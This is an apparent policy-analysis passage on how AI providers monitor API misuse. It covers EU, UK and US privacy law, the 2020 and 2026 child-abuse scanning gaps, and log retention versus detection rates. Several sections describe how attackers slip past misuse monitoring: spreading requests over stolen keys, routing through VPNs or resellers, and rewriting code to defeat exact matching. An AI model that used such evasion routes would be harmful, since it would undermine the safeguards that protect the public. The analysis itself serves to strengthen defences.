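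OpenAI's system handles a malicious customer better, because OpenAI receives the category and severity of each alert and can suspend the account. But a firm that tests other companies' security might trigger the same severe alerts every day. OpenAI couldn't tell that firm from a malicious customer without the text of the conversations, and a customer that appeals a suspension decides which text to send. If OpenAI also kept a digital fingerprint of each stored conversation, it could at least check that nobody had edited the text.

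Even an honest company can have a dishonest employee, possibly on the security team that receives the alerts. A thief who breaks into the customer's cloud account, rather than just stealing its API key, might delete the logs. The customer could reduce both risks by sending alerts to two separate teams and keeping the logs in storage that nobody can erase before a set date.

The provider might also need the text for a serious incident report under the AI Act's Code of Practice, and with no log of its own, it would have to ask the customer. Contracts for these systems should require customers to preserve the text after a severe alert and hand it over if the law requires a report. The contracts could also let the provider suspend a customer that doesn't respond to an alert within, say, 24 hours.

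### Attacks spread across customers

Each customer sees only its own traffic, so each victim of the French-speaking activist who rotated between stolen keys would have seen only a small amount of odd activity.

Splitting the logs among customers can make an attacker much harder to catch. Take the earlier example, in which a classifier flags 5% of an attacker's requests and 1% of an ordinary user's. Suppose the attacker spreads 400 requests evenly over 40 stolen keys, each belonging to a different customer, so that each customer sees ten of them. If an alert needs three flags, any given customer has a 1.2% chance of getting one, and there is a 37% chance that at least one of the 40 does. A provider that could link all 400 requests, and acted after ten flags, would catch the attacker 99.6% of the time. These figures ignore flags on the real owners' requests, which would make the attacker harder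 to pick out in both cases.

The provider may not need anyone's text to link the requests. If all 40 keys are suddenly used from the same server, the provider could match the IP addresses and add up the flags. This works for a provider that runs the service itself and receives alert categories, as OpenAI does. It is harder when Amazon or Google operates the safeguards and the data stay in that company's cloud, because an attacker could use keys from both clouds and neither company would see the whole pattern. Attackers can also avoid an IP match by sending each key's traffic through a different address.

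Customers could instead share clues, such as fingerprints of malicious code found in prompts. Private set intersection lets two companies find the entries their lists have in common without revealing the rest. But it finds only exact matches, and an attacker can use an AI model to rewrite the code for each victim. Detecting the rewritten code would mean comparing the meaning of requests, which requires access to text from several customers at once. EFS could do that only if its automated systems were allowed to look across customers' storage, and a bank that joined to keep control of its logs might not agree to that.

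## Is monitoring weaker in some regions because the laws differ?

There is no public evidence that any frontier AI company monitors Europeans less than Americans because of the law. Other technology companies have done so, most clearly in December 2020, when Facebook stopped scanning private messages in the EU for images of child abuse. The nearest equivalent in AI is a safety feature for teenagers that OpenAI at first held back from the EU.

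### What would count as evidence?

To show that differences in law weaken monitoring in some regions, someone would have to compare the same model, sold on the same terms, in two regions. They would need to find that the company scans less, deletes logs sooner or reviews flags more slowly in one of them because of the law. A bank in Frankfurt with zero data retention (ZDR) is monitored less than a student in Ohio, but a bank in Ohio could have negotiated the same terms, so this difference is not evidence that the law weakens monitoring.

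A company that faces different laws in different places can respond in four ways:

| Response | What the company does | What outsiders would see |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest rule everywhere | Designs its monitoring for European law and uses it worldwide | Identical terms, with short retention and little human review |
| Loosest rule wherever allowed | Monitors everyone as US law permits until a European authority objects | Identical terms, with long retention and an occasional forced retreat in Europe |
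| Regional split | Runs different systems in different regions | Different retention periods, features or review times |
| Withdrawal or delay | Keeps a model or feature out of Europe, or launches it there later | Gaps in what Europeans can use |

A company might have applied the strictest rule to everyone, so identical terms across regions don't prove that strict laws have no effect. Checking whether the shared rule is closer to the limits of American or European law can help show whether this happened.

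Published terms also show only part of what a company does. For example, an outsider can't see whether a classifier flags a prompt at a score of 0.8 in Ohio and 0.9 in Lyon. No AI company seems to publish its number of flags, number of bans or review times by region.

### Facebook's suicide detection

In November 2017 Facebook began extending software that checks for signs of suicidal intent to countries outside the United States, "except in the EU at present". The software's alerts had led to more than 100 welfare checks by first responders in the previous month, according to Facebook's *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time* (2017). The company later said it had helped first responders reach around 3,500 people worldwide in a year, as quoted in Becker's Hospital Review's *Here's why Facebook's suicide screening tool is used in the US*.

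Facebook did not roll out its suicide prevention AI in Europe, and it never clearly explained why. Fortune (2017) reported that an executive cited "sensitivities" in the EU but declined to discuss them. VICE News' *Facebook legally can't roll out its suicide prevention AI in Europe* attributed the decision to the region's privacy laws, although Facebook would not confirm the exact reason.

Privacy law is still the most likely explanation. A suspicion that someone is suicidal is health data, and EU law restricted the use of health data even before the GDPR applied in 2018. It is much harder to say how much harm the exclusion did, because nobody knows how many Europeans the software would have reached or how many of them already had help.

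### The scanning gap of 2020

The ePrivacy Directive, the EU's law on confidential communications, generally bars companies from monitoring people's messages without their consent. It began to cover webmail and messaging apps on 21 December 2020, before lawmakers had agreed on an exception for detecting child abuse.

Companies facing the same EU privacy rules made opposite choices about detecting child abuse. Facebook switched off its detection tools for private messages in the EU, while Microsoft changed nothing, according to the International Institute of Communications' *Child abuse detection scaled down in face of EU privacy rules* (2020). Google, LinkedIn, Roblox and Yubo also promised to continue detection.

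The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for reports of online child abuse, measured the effect. Reports concerning the EU fell by 46% in the first three weeks, 51% in the first six and 58% in the first 18. NCMEC (2022) also published figures for the full years:

| | 2020 | 2021 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports worldwide | 21,751,085 | 29,397,681 | +35% |
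| Reports passed to EU countries | 1,046,350 | 555,831 | −47% |
| Files in those EU reports | 4,265,151 | 1,783,478 | −58% |

If EU reports had grown as fast as the world total, there would have been about 1.41 million in 2021, or 860,000 more than NCMEC passed on. That gap probably overstates the law's effect, since reports from other regions may have risen for unrelated reasons. NCMEC acknowledged that other factors can affect the figures. The decline also continued through 2021, even though a temporary exception took effect on 2 August, according to Global Child Exploitation Policy's *Voluntary Detection by Online Platforms*.

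Critics dispute what the reports measure. EDRi (2023), a European digital rights network, pointed out that Meta supplied 85% of all reports to NCMEC in 2022, so the total depends heavily on one company's scanning. Meta's own analysis of two months in 2020 found that 90% of the content it detected resembled earlier reports, and that six videos accounted for half of the child exploitation content it reported. Irish police received 4,192 referrals in 2020. They classed 852 as child abuse material and 471 as definitely not child abuse material, and put most of the rest in categories such as "age undetermined" or "below the threshold".

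In *Chat control*, Patrick Breyer, then a member of the European Parliament for the Pirate Party, welcomed the fall. He calculated that reports of EU Facebook users to the police had dropped from 1,100 a day to 600, and argued that this protected thousands of innocent people. He cited a Swiss police figure that 90% of such reports contained nothing criminal. NCMEC then examined every report it had made available to the Swiss police in 2020, and estimated that at least 63% of those based on images contained graphic abuse.

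The fall in reports shows that Facebook detected much less in the EU after the law changed, but not how many abused children went unnoticed. Privacy law can therefore produce a regional gap in monitoring.

This precedent is weaker for AI than it looks. The GDPR had applied for two and a half years by then, and Facebook had scanned messages throughout. The ePrivacy Directive protects messages between people, so it probably doesn't cover a conversation between one person and a chatbot. It might cover messages between users, which OpenAI now allows on some of its services. The EU's exception applies only to child sexual abuse, so scanning messages between users for fraud could be harder to justify than scanning prompts.

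### The gap of 2026

The temporary exception expired on 3 April 2026, after the European Parliament voted against extending it, but this time Meta kept scanning. Microsoft's *Reaffirming our commitment to child safety* (2026) is a joint statement issued that day in which Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap promised to continue their voluntary action but complained that the expiry "clouds the legal certainty" they had relied on.

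Germany's federal police, the BKA, had warned of a drastic fall in reports, but the number fell only slightly. In June, the BKA was still receiving more than 500 a day from NCMEC, according to *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* (Meister, 2026). The 2024 average was about 560 a day, based on the annual total in *Bundeslagebild Sexualdelikte gegen Kinder und Jugendliche 2024* (BMI, BKA and UBSKM, 2025). The BKA told Meister that the number often fluctuates and that it couldn't establish a specific link between the fall and the end of the exception. Only a little over half of the reports were relevant to criminal law.

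The EU restored the exception on 31 July, and it now runs until 3 April 2028, according to *EU Failure on Child Safety*, a campaign page from the IWF, a British charity that works to remove abuse images. The new version exempts encrypted messaging services, according to CP24's *EU renews online child sex abuse detection powers* (2026).

The exception was missing both times, but reports halved in 2020 and barely changed in Germany in 2026. The main difference seems to be that Meta was willing to take the legal risk the second time. The IWF argues that companies need legal certainty because some will stop scanning without it. The worry is reasonable, especially for smaller companies that can't afford a long legal fight, but events in 2026 suggest that the largest companies may keep scanning without it.

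A company's technical choices can matter as much as the law. Meta found 3.6 million items of child abuse material from EU users in 2023 but 1.5 million in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Implementation of Regulation (EU) 2021/1232* (2025). That is also a fall of 58%, though the exception was in force throughout both years. Reported incidents fell worldwide too, from 36.2 million to 29.2 million. According to the NZ Herald, NCMEC thought the most likely cause was Facebook's introduction of end-to-end encryption, which prevents the company from reading messages.

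### Do AI companies treat Europeans differently?

OpenAI's terms give little sign of weaker monitoring in Europe. In its European privacy policy, OpenAI says it prevents misuse "including by monitoring any Content submitted or exchanged on our platforms". The same clause appears in its *Korea privacy policy* and in the policy on the Albanian-language version of its website. The Korean clause is new. In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) told Korean users that it might use their data to prevent misuse but did not mention monitoring content. Europeans can object to processing based on legitimate interests, but that right can limit monitoring only when someone uses it.

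Anthropic's 30-day rule doesn't distinguish between regions either. It applies "on every platform where these models are offered", and Anthropic lists no exception for Europe. If Anthropic had designed its monitoring around European law, it would probably have started with a more limited rule, so it looks more like Anthropic is applying the loosest rule wherever that is allowed.

After complaints from banks, healthcare providers and law firms, Anthropic offered eligible organisations exemptions from the rule without limiting them to one region. This suggests that European law did not force the change, since European customers should then have been the first to benefit. Competition was another reason. Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* reports that OpenAI and other rivals had kept zero data retention. It quotes Aaron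 Levie, the head of the software company Box, who predicted that Anthropic would change its position because "they'll see it in the revenue".

The GDPR may still have contributed, since customers gave it as one reason for avoiding the models. If so, European law helped reduce what Anthropic stores for customers everywhere, and a comparison between regions would not show the effect.

Data residency comes closer to creating a regional difference in monitoring, because OpenAI's API customers can store content in Europe only if they are approved for restricted logging. A German company that stores its content there could have less of it logged than an American company on the default terms. But the same condition applies to storage in Asia, and American companies can also apply for restricted logging. The difference depends more on what the customer chooses and OpenAI approves than on where the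 customer is based.

Monitoring could technically differ by region. When a US court let OpenAI stop preserving deleted chats, the court exempted European logs that the company had already set aside, so OpenAI must have some way of distinguishing European logs from others. European institutions can also arrange their own monitoring, as the Commission does with GPT@EC.

### The delay to age prediction

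OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) announced on 20 January that ChatGPT would start estimating whether users were under 18, so it could give teenagers extra protection from violent, sexual and other sensitive content. The feature would reach the EU "in the coming weeks to account for regional requirements".

The system uses signals such as the account's age, the times of day the user is active and the general topics they discuss. It is therefore a form of automated profiling, even though it is meant to protect users rather than catch misuse. A teenager who had given a false age would have gone without the extra protections for longer in Europe than in the United States.

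It isn't clear how long the delay lasted. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* doesn't currently mention an EU exclusion. It has a separate rule for Italy, where adults who want to prove their age may have to provide both a selfie and an identity document. According to Constantin's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), OpenAI began a global rollout of ChatGPT for Teens, which relies on age prediction, on 18 August. If that rollout included the EU from the start, the delay lasted between a few weeks and seven months.

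This is the best example of a regional difference in AI safety, because OpenAI itself attributed the delay to regional requirements, although it didn't say which ones. The delay appears to have been temporary. There is no similar announcement about classifiers for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

EU law also pushes companies to monitor more. On 31 August, ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot that the EU placed under the strictest tier of the Digital Services Act. OpenAI has four months to comply with duties to assess and reduce risks involving illegal content, users' wellbeing and public security, according to The Straits Times' *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026). The United States has no federal equivalent, so OpenAI could eventually have stronger legal reasons to look for some kinds of harm in Europe than at home.

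### Britain and the United States

Britain has made it easier to justify monitoring for crime. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added a list of "recognised legitimate interests" to British data protection law, including detecting, investigating or preventing crime. A company that relies on this interest doesn't have to balance it against people's rights.

A provider must still show that the processing is necessary, which was the hardest condition for a 30-day log to meet under the GDPR. The condition that the Act removes was a close call. The change also applies only to crime, whereas providers look for some behaviour that may be legal, such as trying to get around a model's safeguards out of curiosity. The extra limits on sensitive data remain, although Britain's exception for preventing unlawful acts is broader than Ireland's.

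British law now allows more monitoring than French law, but OpenAI's terms give no sign that it monitors people in Britain more than people in France. One privacy policy covers the EEA, Britain and Switzerland. The change in British law is recent, however, and running a separate system for one country might cost more than it is worth.

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. Federal wiretapping law lets communications providers monitor traffic where necessary to protect their own rights or property, and they can give the authorities the contents of messages in an emergency that threatens someone's life. California's consumer privacy law, which comes closest to the European approach, requires companies to collect and keep only what is reasonably necessary and proportionate, but lets them refuse to delete data they need for security.

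American law mostly permits monitoring without requiring it. Even for child abuse images, companies must report what they find but don't have to search (*Putting the Count Back Into Accountability*, 2024).

State AI safety laws don't require companies to keep prompts either. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. They must report those incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline. A company needs to notice an incident before it can report one, but neither law requires it to scan users' conversations or store them for a set period.

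Looser privacy law in the United States hasn't led to uniformly stricter monitoring there, partly because AI companies sold zero data retention to American businesses that wanted it, and no law prohibited this. How closely a provider monitors a business now probably depends much more on the business's contract than on its country.

### Could attackers exploit a regional gap?

Suppose a provider kept European users' text for seven days and American users' text for 30. If it used IP addresses to tell the two groups apart, an attacker anywhere could get the shorter period by routing traffic through Frankfurt with a virtual private network (VPN), which costs a few euros a month.

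The provider could check billing addresses and payment cards as well, or apply the longer period to everyone using a VPN. But the GDPR protects people based on where they are, not where their traffic appears to come from. If the woman in Lyon used a VPN server in Chicago, she would keep her European rights, and the provider would apply the wrong rule to her.

An attacker could also go through a reseller, which buys access to a model and sells it to its own customers. The provider may see only one European business, even if thousands of unknown people use the model through it. The attacker wouldn't need a European address or bank card. The provider could reduce this risk by requiring a separate code for each end user and by refusing to restrict logging for resellers it can't check.

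Attackers have already got around this kind of restriction by stealing API keys. A thief with several keys would do best to use one from a customer with restricted logging, and that customer could as easily be in Texas as in Bavaria. There doesn't seem to be a published case of an attacker choosing a region because its monitoring was weaker. This could be because there is no regional gap in monitoring, or because attackers exploited one without anyone noticing.

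Some attackers can avoid monitoring by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The developer doesn't see the prompts, so differences between European and American privacy law don't affect what it can detect.

This limits the damage a regional gap could do, but doesn't eliminate it. The spies and criminals Anthropic caught in 2025 and 2026 used Claude even though open-weight models were available. They may have found Claude better, or underestimated their chances of being caught. A regional gap would matter most for attackers who need a frontier model and can't steal access to an unmonitored account. There may be few of them, but they include the people frontier companies most want to stop. As open-weight models improve, more attackers will manage without a frontier model, and monitoring will achieve less in every region.

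### Would less surveillance mean less detection?

Privacy campaigners argue that limits on monitoring protect innocent people and don't necessarily help criminals. The scanning law offers some support for the first point. According to EDRi, Irish police kept data on people named in referrals even after deciding that the images weren't abuse, so a mistaken report could have lasting consequences.

Error rates also depend heavily on what a company is looking for. Google's matching tool compares files with digital fingerprints of known abuse images. Human reviewers rejected 10 of the 1,834 items it flagged in 2024, or about 0.5%, according to the European Commission. Yubo, a social app popular with teenagers, looks for new abuse images and for adults grooming children. Its moderators took no action in 13% of the cases its software flagged as grooming.

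Misuse monitoring is more like Yubo's task than Google's, because a request for malware can be innocent or criminal depending on who sends it and why. Reducing AI monitoring would therefore probably spare more innocent people than reducing the matching of known images by the same amount.

The scanning law is harder to use as evidence for the second half of the claim. The Commission found that it had too little data to say definitively whether the law was proportionate. It saw no sign that the law was disproportionate, and noted that thousands of children had been identified during the reporting period. Nobody has shown how many of those children the police would have found without the scanning.

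For AI, a shorter log could work nearly as well as a longer one. In the earlier example of a mediocre classifier, acting on ten flags in 400 requests caught 99.6% of attackers and 0.8% of ordinary users. A 30-day log would be long enough for this if the 400 requests were spread over three weeks.

A seven-day log holds only about 133 of those requests at a time. Suppose the provider checks the log at the end of each week and acts when it finds six flags. It then has a 66% chance of catching an attacker in any one week and a 96% chance over all three weeks. It wrongly catches about 0.7% of ordinary users. The shorter log misses an extra 3.6% of attackers and often takes longer to catch the others, but the provider stores less than a quarter as much text.

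An attacker who spread the 400 requests over 40 weeks, sending ten a week, would almost certainly never reach either log's threshold. A running count of flags, kept for all 40 weeks without any text, would still catch that attacker 99.6% of the time.
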